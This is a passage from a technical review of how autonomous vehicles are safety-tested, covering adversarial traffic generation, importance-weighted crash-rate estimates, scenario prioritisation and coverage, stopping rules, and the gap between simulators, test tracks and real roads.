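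Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by leaving nearly all moves alone. Other cars choose among 33 moves every second, consisting of a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Normally they choose each move as often as drivers did in Michigan motorway recordings. For every nearby car, the program also calculates:

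criticality of a move = its probability in ordinary traffic × the estimated chance that it leads to a crash

If any car has a criticality above zero, the one with the highest total becomes the attacker for that second. With probability ε, the attacker chooses its move as it would in ordinary traffic, which is the defensive safeguard. Otherwise, it chooses a move with probability proportional to that move's criticality. Every move that the program leaves unaltered has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the product. The program altered only about 6 of the more than 350 moves that nearby cars made per mile.

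Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles on 400-metre drives, stopping when the reported 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimate. The vehicle that followed written rules needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million. The one trained by reinforcement learning needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer.

When the tests were repeated ten times at each of three values of ε, the average for the learned vehicle ranged from 2,270 to 9,400. This large spread is a reason for caution about the stopping rule, because the reported error stays small until a rare, heavily weighted crash occurs, and a study may stop before that happens.

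The estimated chance of a crash is another weak point. The manufacturer's software is usually secret, so the program calculates this chance using standard models of human driving. If those models predict no danger in a situation that the real software mishandles, the program leaves the traffic unaltered, and the resulting crash is as rare in the tests as on the road. If no other move in the run was altered, the crash has a weight of 1. One such crash in 23,200 tests would raise the learned vehicle's estimated crash rate to about 270 times its true value, but most studies of that size would contain no such crash.

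### Learning only from the critical moments

In their next method, the Michigan researchers replaced the fixed ε with a neural network that sets, at each critical moment, the probability that the attacker makes its adversarial move. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because nearly all the training data comes from moments when nothing dangerous could happen. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) deleted those moments and joined the remaining ones together. In a trial where the network's only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while one trained on the full data made no progress.

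To measure a crash rate, Feng and colleagues instead gave the network zero reward for a run without a crash, and for a run with one:

reward = −(weight under the current network) × (weight under the distribution that produced the run)

A crash that is still too rare in the tests has a large weight and brings a large penalty. The network therefore learns to make such crashes more common, which reduces the error of the estimate.

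An early version underestimated the crash rate because it collected training data using the same network it was training. Once the network had shifted away from some kinds of crash, they rarely appeared in the data, so training rarely penalized the network for missing them. The number of crashes rose during training, which made the method appear to be working. Feng and colleagues fixed the problem by drawing all the training data from a fixed distribution.

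With the corrected version, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. A 25-kilometre drive took 1,800 instead of 1.7 million, and a simulated German roundabout took 3,760 instead of 8.9 million.

The researchers checked the motorway result against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, in which the vehicle crashed 0.158 times per million drives. It crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial tests, and after weighting, the rate agreed with the ordinary one. The types of crash and the impact speeds also agreed. This is a strong check on the overall crash rate but a weaker one on individual kinds of failure, because the ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes. A kind that accounts for a tenth of them would have appeared about four times.

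Feng and colleagues then used the method to test a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, on a 4-kilometre motorway track and an urban track, both in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which synchronised the virtual cars with the real car's movements and made them visible to Autoware. The attacking cars could therefore cause crashes without damaging anything. The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one.

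The paper estimates a speed-up of about 100,000 times, since ordinary tests would have taken 25 million and 21 million drives. Nobody could have carried out that many on a track, so the track results, unlike the simulated ones, have no ordinary test results to confirm them. So few adversarial tests could also miss rarer kinds of crash. If a kind of crash occurs in 1% of the adversarial tests, there is about a one in five chance that it will not appear in 156 tests.

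Later work such as *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) has extended the approach, but extending it does not replicate the earlier results. In their comparisons, Zhao, O'Kelly, Feng and their colleagues all tested their own methods in their own simulators. A harder test would be for outsiders to plant several faults in a driving system, measure how often each causes a crash, and check whether the estimated crash rate accounts for the crashes from every fault.

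### How much the traffic distribution matters

Every weight contains p(s), the probability of the scenario in ordinary traffic. If hard braking after a cut-in is twice as common as engineers assume, the crashes it causes are twice as common as they calculate, however many tests they run. Feng and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if it has the same expected value as their simulation of natural traffic. It is unbiased for real roads only if that simulation matches real traffic, and errors in how the simulator represents the vehicle can also bias it.

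The simulation has to represent rare behaviour accurately, but recordings are least informative there. In the lane-change study, an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the recorded values of x, the inverse of time-to-collision, almost equally well, differing by 0.23% on a standard measure of fit. Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential because it was simpler. The table shows the effect such a choice can have by comparing an exponential and a Pareto distribution that both have a mean of 0.1 per second. The shape of the Pareto curve is invented, not taken from the study.

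| Time-to-collision below | Exponential, per million cut-ins | Pareto, per million cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 368,000 | 349,000 |
| 5 s | 135,000 | 134,000 |
| 2 s | 6,700 | 12,100 |
| 1 s | 45 | 570 |
| 0.5 s | 0.002 | 8 |

The two distributions are nearly the same down to five seconds. But a vehicle that crashes in cut-ins below one second has a crash rate about 13 times higher under the Pareto distribution, and one that crashes only below half a second has a rate 4,000 times higher. Data on 174,000 cut-ins would be enough to distinguish the distributions at one second, where the Pareto predicts about 100 cases and the other predicts 8. At half a second, the Pareto predicts one or two cases and the other predicts none, which is too small a difference to distinguish them. The estimated crash rate therefore depends more on the choice of distribution for safer vehicles, and the recordings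 can't be used to check that choice.

The car-following study assumed that the leading car's random accelerations follow a bell curve. With the published settings, that car's acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² is then eight standard deviations from the average and would happen roughly once in ten million years of driving, although real drivers brake that hard in emergencies. The model underestimates hard braking partly because the researchers smoothed the measured accelerations over 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds, which reduces the peaks of brief, hard braking. The estimated crash rate is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a large factor.

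Feng and colleagues took the frequency of each move directly from recordings instead of fitting a curve. But in both of their studies the other cars could not brake harder than 4 m/s², and the recordings for the 2021 study came only from dry motorways in daylight. For that study, they compared about 20,000 kilometres of simulated traffic with the recordings and found very similar speeds and gaps. Human drivers on American motorways average about 770,000 kilometres between crashes, so this comparison mostly covers uneventful driving. On the other hand, the model may produce too many crashes, because its drivers choose their moves independently and two of them may head for the same gap when real drivers would have noticed each other.

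As O'Kelly and colleagues argue, their method still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when the traffic distribution is wrong. A developer can study and fix those scenarios whatever their probability, but a wrong distribution makes the estimated crash rate unreliable.

Engineers can at least measure how much the assumption matters. Changing p changes only the weights, so the same test runs can give a crash rate for each plausible traffic distribution, provided the tests reach far enough into the tail. In the cross-entropy example, a vehicle that crashes below one second would get a rate of 45 per million cut-ins under the exponential distribution and about 570 under the Pareto. A report that gave only the 45, with a standard error of 10%, would leave out the much larger uncertainty about which distribution is right.

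## Choosing which scenarios to run first and when to stop

Engineers end up with more dangerous scenarios than they can run, whichever method they use to generate them, and they have to test every new version of the software again. They therefore have to choose which scenarios to run first and decide when further tests are no longer worth running.

### Severity or expected harm

Suppose an engineer has three types of scenario to choose from. In A, a car cuts in close ahead. In B, a coach drives the wrong way up the motorway. In C, the car ahead rolls back in a queue. The figures in the table are invented. The last column shows the expected harm, which is frequency times severity times chance of failure.

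| Scenario | Frequency | Severity of a failure | Chance of failure | Expected harm per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 in a billion hours | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |

Ranked by severity, the order is B, A, C. Ranked by expected harm, it is A, C, B.

Expected harm is the better guide to which known fault a developer should fix first. In a fleet that drives 50 million hours a year, A would cause 50 units of harm, C would cause 5 and B would cause 2.5.

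Severe scenarios are worth running first partly because their frequency is so uncertain. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, in which B would probably not have happened even once. B causes more harm than C if it is more than twice as common as the engineer assumes, and more than A if it is more than 20 times as common.

The engineer also needs only 2 runs on average to see a failure in B, compared with 100 in A and 1,000 in C. If a single failure is enough to find and fix the fault, each run removes on average 25 units of expected harm per billion hours in B, 10 in A and 0.1 in C. The order is again B, A, C, but mainly because the vehicle fails so often in B. If the vehicle failed in only one in 1,000 runs of B, B would come last despite its severity.

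Engineers rarely know the chance of failure before they test. They could start with ten runs of each type, which would almost certainly reveal the failure in B but have only about a 10% chance of revealing the one in A. Most of the remaining budget should then go to A.

### A relevance score for thirteen cars

In 2023 the reinsurance company Swiss Re and its partners tested thirteen cars with automatic emergency braking on a German proving ground. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024) objected in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* that Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, selects its tests mainly by how often crashes occur and so leaves out rarer but more severe ones. They extracted crash scenarios from Swiss Re's accident databases and gave each a relevance score based on its frequency and average severity. This produced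 a list of 224 possible tests involving other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and objects on the road.

The score leaves out the chance of failure. If it were frequency times severity, A and C would tie, and B would score a thousandth as much. Leaving out the chance of failure makes sense for a rating in which every car faces the same list, but a developer cannot tell from the score where a particular car is weak. Swiss Re also keeps its scenario weights private, so outsiders cannot check them.

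To save time, the testers started each scenario at its lowest speed and went up in steps of 10 km/h until the car no longer braked. They counted all higher speeds as failures. If a car did not respond by day, they usually skipped the night test too. Each car drove an average of 72 of the 224 tests, with a range of 26 to 161. This stopping rule assumes that a higher speed is always harder, which Di Lillo and colleagues considered reasonable but did not check. They also ran each test only once, so they could not tell which differences between cars were due to chance.

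A prototype that relied only on lidar came first. With European accident weights, the study estimated that it would prevent 13% more collisions with other cars than the next-best car, and 43% more with pedestrians and cyclists. With American weights, the figures were 16% and 25%. Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, funded the study but, according to the paper, had no part in its design or analysis. The study did not measure needless braking, which may have been more frequent in the prototype than it would be in a car on sale.

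The other rankings depended heavily on the weights. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, switching from European to American weights moved one car from second to eighth and another from eighth to second, even though the test results were the same. An error in the assumed frequencies could therefore change a ranking as much as a real difference in braking.

### What a coverage figure counts

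Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of high-risk scenarios and listed coverage among the field's research gaps. One difficulty is that the same tests can cover most of one set and almost none of another.

Coverage of the operational design domain measures how much of the range of road types, weather and other conditions the tests include. Random routes give poor coverage. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note, for example, that the CARLA simulator's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts. Engineers can instead list the road layouts and select tests for each. In *SUNRISE*, Zhang, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) describe an assessment framework in which testers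 retrieve stored scenarios to cover both the vehicle's design domain and its behaviour.

Coverage of parameter ranges is the share of each parameter's values that appear in at least one test. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported 100% coverage from 1,024 simulations. They divided five parameters, such as the vehicle's speed and a pedestrian's distance, into five to nine values each, so nine well-chosen tests could have reached 100%. The values form 15,120 combinations, and the simulations included at most 7% of them.

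Covering every combination of values is much harder. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take one computer more than 12 years to simulate at 40 seconds per run. Far fewer tests are needed for a covering array for pairs, which is a list of tests that includes every pair of values for any two parameters at least once. Any two parameters have 25 pairs of values, and each test contains one of them, so the minimum is 25 tests. Exactly 25 tests can cover at most six parameters, but a few dozen are enough for ten.

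Any three of these parameters have 125 combinations of values, so a pairwise list of 40 tests covers at most 32% of them and may miss a failure that occurs only in one of the rest. It can also miss failures between the chosen values. If the cut-in example is tested with initial gaps of 5, 18.75, 32.5, 46.25 and 60 metres, and both cars drive at their usual speeds, the new software stops in time from the four larger gaps. At 5 metres it hits the car ahead just as hard as the old software does. Even a complete set of combinations would therefore not reveal the rule that ignores objects first seen closer than 16 metres.

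Coverage of failure types is the range of failures that the tests can reveal, which depends on the checks as well as the scenarios. If testers check only for collisions, a vehicle that never moves passes every test. Collision checks alone could also miss failures like that of Autoware, an open-source driving system that never changed lanes in tests by Li and colleagues, even when it had enough room.

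### Counting causes instead of crashes

If a search produces a thousand crashes from a single defect, a developer looking for faults should count them as one fault. DoppelTest, a test generator in which the software under test drives every car, produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios. According to Li and colleagues, only four were distinct, and the other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that should not have affected the vehicle.

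Some crashes are not the vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes found by another generator, AV-Fuzzer, in which other road users were responsible for 151. Engineers can label these crashes before looking for causes in the software.

They can then sort the rest by what happened, for example by the manoeuvre and the part of the software that made the wrong decision. But crashes that look alike may have different causes, so it is more reliable to correct the suspected defect and run all thousand scenarios again. If 990 crashes disappear, the other ten probably have another cause, or the correction was incomplete.

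Grouping crashes helps find faults but is unsuitable for estimating a crash rate. That estimate has to include every crash with its proper weight, because a defect that causes crashes in many common situations does more harm than one that needs a rare coincidence.

Engineers also should not discard scenarios in advance because they seem equivalent. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive, one of the neural-network autopilots from the CCTest study, at a merge with another car 35 metres from the merging point. LMDrive pulled out ahead of that car. When they added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merging point, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car should have made no difference.

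### Exploring, probing and stopping

After finding a failure, engineers have to divide the remaining runs between probing it and exploring elsewhere. Probing shows how far the failure extends and how severe it can become. It takes few runs when only one parameter varies. An engineer who knows that a vehicle crashes at a gap of 5 metres and is safe at 60 can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary between crashing and safe gaps, and repeat. Ten runs locate the boundary to within about 5 centimetres, provided there is only one. With several parameters, the boundary becomes a surface and takes many more runs to map.

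Exploring finds unrelated faults, but it finds fewer as the common ones run out. It therefore makes sense to use most runs for exploring at first, then shift them to probing as new types of failure become rarer. Some runs should stay random throughout, in case the search has settled on one region. Engineers can also use these random runs to estimate how much they are still missing.

The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, does this with one division:

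chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of runs

If 400 randomly drawn runs have revealed several types of failure, six of which occurred only once, the chance that the next run reveals a new type is about 6 / 400, or 1.5%. This is because each of the 400 runs was equally likely to come last, and only six would have revealed a new type in that position, since no other run showed the same type of failure.

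At that rate, a new type would appear after about 67 more runs on average. At 40 seconds each, those runs would take about 45 minutes in a simulator, so stopping would be hard to justify. Stopping might be reasonable on a test track, where runs cost much more. The decision also depends on how severe an undiscovered failure could be, which the estimate does not measure.

The 1.5% estimate is uncertain. Chance could easily have produced four or eight single occurrences instead of six, which would give 1% or 2%. The result also depends on how the engineer groups failures. Splitting a type with five crashes into five types with one crash each would raise the estimate to 2.75%. Like the formula from Weng and colleagues, the estimate applies to scenarios as the engineer draws them, not as they occur in traffic.

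The estimate also doesn't hold for an adaptive search, because its runs are not independent. Suppose an evolutionary search finds one type of failure in its first 20 runs and spends the next 380 on variations of it. No type has occurred exactly once, so the formula gives zero, even though the search has barely explored other scenarios. A search that rewards unfamiliar failures can make the estimate too high. To use the formula, engineers need a separate batch of random runs.

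### Whether passing a hard test covers the easy ones

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues propose a stricter way to choose tests. They argue that a test is informative only if the vehicle can pass it but would fail if it kept its initial speed. In the cut-in example, a vehicle that did not notice a car merging 60 metres ahead would still be 10 metres behind it after five seconds, so it would pass a five-second test.

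This rule works well for collision tests, but it is too narrow for a whole test programme. Scenarios in which the vehicle should keep going can reveal needless braking, which may cause a rear-end crash.

They also argue that testers can skip easier or intermediate cases only if the autopilot is rational and determinate. Rational means that if it passes a hard test, it also passes easier versions of that test. Determinate means that if it completes a manoeuvre from the beginning, it also completes it when started from any point along the way.

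To check these properties, they tested how eight open autopilots merged, changed lanes and crossed junctions in simulation. They made each test easier by moving the approaching car further away or leaving more room beyond the junction. Five of the eight, including the four from the CCTest study, sometimes failed an easier test after passing a harder one.

Li and colleagues conclude that, for some autopilots, such failures make the principle of testing critical cases completely ineffective, but their results do not support so strong a conclusion. The table lists every combination of autopilot and manoeuvre in which these failures occurred and gives the failures as a percentage of the tests.

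| Autopilot and manoeuvre | Failures near the limit of what was possible | Failures after passing a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, lane change | 29.4% | 3.9% |
| InterFuser, merge | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| InterFuser, lane change | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| MILE, traffic lights | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Transfuser, merge | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| LMDrive, merge | 2.5% | 4.9% |

In five of the six rows, most failures occurred near the limit, so that is still the best place to start. But an autopilot that passes those tests still needs the easier ones, and LMDrive failed more often in the easier ones. Chance may also explain some of the apparent irrationality. An autopilot that crashes in one run in 20 at every distance will sometimes pass a hard test and then fail an easy one.

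None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. In one example, Apollo braked to a stop from 30 m/s. When the simulation started at 27.5 m/s instead, Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to 27.5 m/s in the run from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

These differences may come from response delay rather than inconsistent decisions by the software. A vehicle halfway through braking already has its brakes on, while one that starts at 27.5 m/s first has to respond. At that speed, a delay of 0.95 seconds would account for all of Apollo's extra distance, and 0.8 seconds for Autoware's. If so, position and speed alone don't fully describe the starting state. Either way, testers cannot assume that a vehicle that succeeds in a long manoeuvre would also succeed if it met the same obstacle later, without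 having begun to brake.

### Fixed and regenerated test suites

A fixed suite makes it easy to compare releases. If the software fails a scenario it passed last month, something has become worse. But developers can tune the software to the suite. A release might pass all 400 of its scenarios and fail 12 of 400 new ones from the same generator. The gap between the two failure rates, 0% and 3%, suggests how far the developer has fitted the software to the old suite.

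Testers can avoid this by generating new scenarios for each release, but then chance affects the comparison. Suppose the old release failed 20 of 400 scenarios and the new one fails 12 of 400 different ones. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the new suite may just have been easier.

Running both releases on the new suite gives a clearer answer. Suppose the old release again fails 20 scenarios and the new one fails 12, including ten that only the old release fails and two that only the new one does. If the releases were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The two new failures also show the developer what the update may have broken. A company can also keep the fixed suite to check that old faults have not returned.

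But new parameter values may not be enough. In the Swiss Re tests, only the lidar prototype reacted to pallets or a tyre lying on the road. Di Lillo and colleagues said the other cars didn't react because tests by organizations like Euro NCAP didn't include such objects. That is plausible but unproven, because the prototype was also the only car with lidar.

The cars did better with a variation on a familiar test. Euro NCAP's tests included a child stepping out from behind an obstacle, but not from behind a group of people. By day, five of the thirteen cars scored above zero for avoiding collisions in the familiar version, and seven did in the unfamiliar one. This suggests that the cars were not prepared only for Euro NCAP's exact scenarios, though they may have been prepared only for its types of hazard.

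A regenerated suite therefore needs new types of scenario as well as new speeds and distances. The framework Zhang and colleagues describe includes monitoring vehicles in service, so that events on the road can supply scenarios missing from the original list.

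## What simulation, track tests and road driving each cost and show

Once engineers have chosen which scenarios to run, they have to decide whether to run them in a simulator, on a closed track or on a public road.

### Five platforms

A simplified simulator gives the driving software the exact position of everything around the car and calculates the car's motion with a few equations. A full sensor simulator produces camera images or lidar data for the software to interpret, and models the forces on the car in more detail. Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds simulated inputs to the vehicle's real computer or control unit. On a closed track, the complete vehicle drives among dummies and soft targets, and on a public road it drives among real people.

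| Platform | Time or cost | What it represents well | Extreme scenarios it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation | 15 to 80 seconds per test | decisions based on exact positions | missed detections, skids |
| Full sensor simulation | 28 to 320 seconds per test | the software from sensor data to braking | failures caused by real sensor noise or hardware delays |
| Hardware in the loop | at least as long as the scenario lasts | the real computer and its delays | failures that depend on real sensors or tyres |
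| Closed track | 10 to 15 minutes per run, after half a day of set-up | the real vehicle, sensors and tyres | severe high-speed crashes between cars |
| Public road | $10 million or more for a field project with meaningful statistics | everything, including how people behave | anything too dangerous to stage among the public |

The simulation times come from tests of two research driving systems in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026). They include the time the search took to choose each scenario. The full simulator was only two to four times slower than the simplified one. At 30 seconds per test, it could run about 2,900 tests in 24 hours. The track times come from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), where around 25 runs took about eight people a full day. If all eight stayed throughout, each run took about two and a half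 person-hours.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing cannot run faster than real time, because the physical computer is designed to receive data at its normal rate. The simulator must also generate data at that rate, which limits how detailed the simulated images can be.

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies about how they combine these platforms. One said that software simulation may be enough to test some functions but cannot reveal hardware failures or delays. Another said that engineers may have to fit a vehicle with cameras, positioning equipment and devices for reading its internal signals before a full-vehicle test. Companies also return to simulation after physical tests, as the software and the scenarios change. Seven of the nine were the researchers' own contacts, so their accounts may not be typical of the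 industry.

### Taking simulated failures to a track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether failures in simulation also happen to a real car. In their scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an early release.

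Researchers simulated 1,294 cases and counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They then took seven cases to a track in California, where a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
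| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the simulated passes held in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Both unsafe cases failed at least twice on the track, so neither was purely a simulator error. In one run, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

These percentages are very uncertain. Even if every run were independent, the true recurrence rate could plausibly be between 24% and 91%, and the true share of passes that hold could be between 68% and almost 100%. The five unsafe runs also varied in seriousness. Only one was a collision, and another broke the 2.5-metre limit by six centimetres.

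Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. A person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended, and in five runs of one case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The equipment also made it hard to stage a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian started late, so the track tests left them out.

Fremont and colleagues measured the pedestrian's actual timing in four track runs and simulated each run five times. The car's path also varied between simulations of the same run. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. On a scale where one metre or one second counts as 1, the largest deviation between two paths averaged 5 to 11 for track against simulation, and 1 to 4 for simulations of the same run.

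### How to divide 20 track runs

Suppose a team has time for 20 track runs. At the rates above, it could expect 12 or 13 unsafe runs if it used all 20 on cases that failed in simulation, and one or two if it used them on cases that passed. But the team already has a warning about the failures from simulation, whereas an unsafe run in a case that passed reveals a danger it did not know about.

To find out how far it can trust the simulator, the team has to measure both rates. The standard error of a share p, measured over n runs, is:

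standard error = √(p(1 − p)) / √n

The numerator is 0.48 for simulated failures and 0.25 for simulated passes. If errors in the two rates matter equally, the team minimizes the total squared error by dividing its runs in the ratio 0.48 to 0.25, or 13 runs for failures and 7 for passes. If an error in the pass rate matters twice as much, the ratio becomes 0.48 to 0.50, or 10 runs for each.

Splitting the runs ten and ten seems better, because a missed failure may reach the road, while a false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time. With only seven simulated passes, there is a 62% chance that all would be safe on the track, which could give the impression that the simulator misses nothing. With ten, the chance is 50%, or 35% if the team chooses only narrowly safe cases, one in ten of which failed in Fremont and colleagues' tests. The other ten runs are enough to try three simulated failures three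 times each. A failure that recurs in 62.5% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three.

A team that wants to estimate the overall failure rate should use nearly all its track runs on cases that passed in simulation, because these make up 98% of the simulated cases. If 1% of them were unsafe on the track, they would contribute almost as many unsafe cases as the simulated failures do.

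### The same test with different results

A simulator can give false confidence by making driving easier than it is in reality, or false alarms by making it harder. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors in one simulator. They drove a small model car around indoor courses with obstacles and repeated the tests in three other ways. The first was pure simulation. In the second, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the car's real sensor data, a method similar to the augmented-reality track tests in Michigan.

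The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Driving system and course | Simulation | Simulated sensors, real car | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

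The camera network had been trained on real images of the first room, which probably explains why it failed on simulated images of that room and on real images of another. The lidar system failed in reality because it located the obstacles inaccurately. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' exact positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time, but the numbers are small and the car was toy-sized and moved at walking pace or slower. The result is better evidence of where simulation goes wrong than of how well mixed reality would work for a full-sized car at 100 km/h.

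Simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, 47% of those they found also occurred in the other simulators. When the search used two simulators at once and favoured scenarios that failed in both, the share rose to 70%. A failure that occurs in several simulators is more believable but may still not be real, because all the simulators may leave out the same thing.

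Even one simulator may give different results for identical inputs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of tests did so, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially unreliable in this way. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists rounding in the physics calculations and small variations in event order or timing among the possible causes. Engineers can repeat each failure several times to check that it recurs, but this won't reveal errors caused by wrong tyre physics, because they recur in every run.

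*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, 76% of which proposed ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Most studies reported some measurement, but only 61 reported more than one kind, such as the accuracy of the sensor data and the behaviour of the vehicle. Even those measurements do not show which differences change a test's result. Correcting a slight timing error may change whether the car brakes or crashes, even if making the camera image more realistic does not.

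### Why a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Worst-case searches are especially vulnerable to these errors. Suppose a vehicle would really stay 3 metres from other cars in every scenario, but the simulator's distances have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A single random scenario would have only about a one in 740 chance of showing a crash. But the lowest of 1,000 simulated distances will on average be about 3.2 metres too low, so a search for the smallest distance will probably report a crash. Running more scenarios makes a false crash more likely, because each one adds another chance of a large error.

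Real simulator errors are not spread evenly like this. Engineers usually check a simulator against ordinary driving, but a worst-case search moves towards hard braking and sharp steering, where the simulator's equations are least reliable. Kou avoided simple vehicle models near rollover for this reason. A guided search makes the problem worse because when a simulator error lowers a scenario's score, the search tries more scenarios like it.

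A simulator can also make a dangerous scenario look safe. This error is harder to notice because the search moves away from the scenario and engineers have no failure to investigate. They can check a suspicious crash in another simulator or on a track, but they will find missed failures only if they also check some scenarios that passed.

### Searching cheaply and confirming expensively

In multi-fidelity testing, engineers run most of the search in a simulator that needs little computing, and use a more accurate simulator or a track where accuracy matters most. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) described an adversary that begins in the least detailed simulator, and *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) used Bayesian optimisation to combine several levels of detail.

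The simplest approach is to search only in the simplified simulator and then check the failures in the full one, but this may not yield any confirmed failures. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tried it on a cut-in scenario, counting a failure when the time-to-collision fell below 0.5 seconds. Their searches averaged 612 tests each in the simplified simulator but found no failure that also occurred in the full one.

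The researchers' own method, SimFusion, chooses a simulator for each scenario. They first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, then trained a program to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two would agree. During the search, SimFusion uses the simplified simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80% and the full one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search that occurred in the full simulator.

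| Scenario and search time | Simplified only | Full only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion clearly found more failures than the search in the full simulator alone, but it is not as clear why. In the cut-in scenario it ran slightly fewer tests than that search, so speed cannot explain the gain there. In the lane-change scenario it found only 22% more failures than choosing between the two simulators at random. Random choice would therefore have found about 36 failures, still more than twice as many as the full simulator alone. The researchers attribute the gains to the learned predictions, but much of the benefit seems to come from using two simulators.

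Overall agreement between the simulators was 78.5% for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. These figures are misleadingly high because most of the agreement came from scenarios that the driving system passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of scenarios led to a failure in both, and at most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other.

SimFusion can miss failures for the same reason. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator and ran them in the full one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane change. The training runs for one of the driving systems took 7.4 hours, longer than any of the searches. This is worthwhile only if engineers use the predictions many times, and they may have to repeat some of the training after a software update. Failures found in the full simulator also need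 confirming, because it is still a simulation.

### Waymo on the driver-assistance tests

Testers usually confirm a simulated failure on a track, but existing track tests may be too easy for a robotaxi. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues described how Waymo ran its vehicle through nine kinds of test that Euro NCAP and NHTSA had designed for driver assistance and emergency braking. They chose mainly tests they expected to be difficult, from protocols dated 2019 to 2021. The vehicle avoided contact in every run.

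Most of the tests, however, did not create the intended emergency. In one, a child dummy steps out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before it went behind the cars, so the vehicle slowed early. The vehicle also detected a cyclist over and under the parked cars, and a stationary car over the roof of the car ahead. Sometimes it slowed because its map showed a junction nearby.

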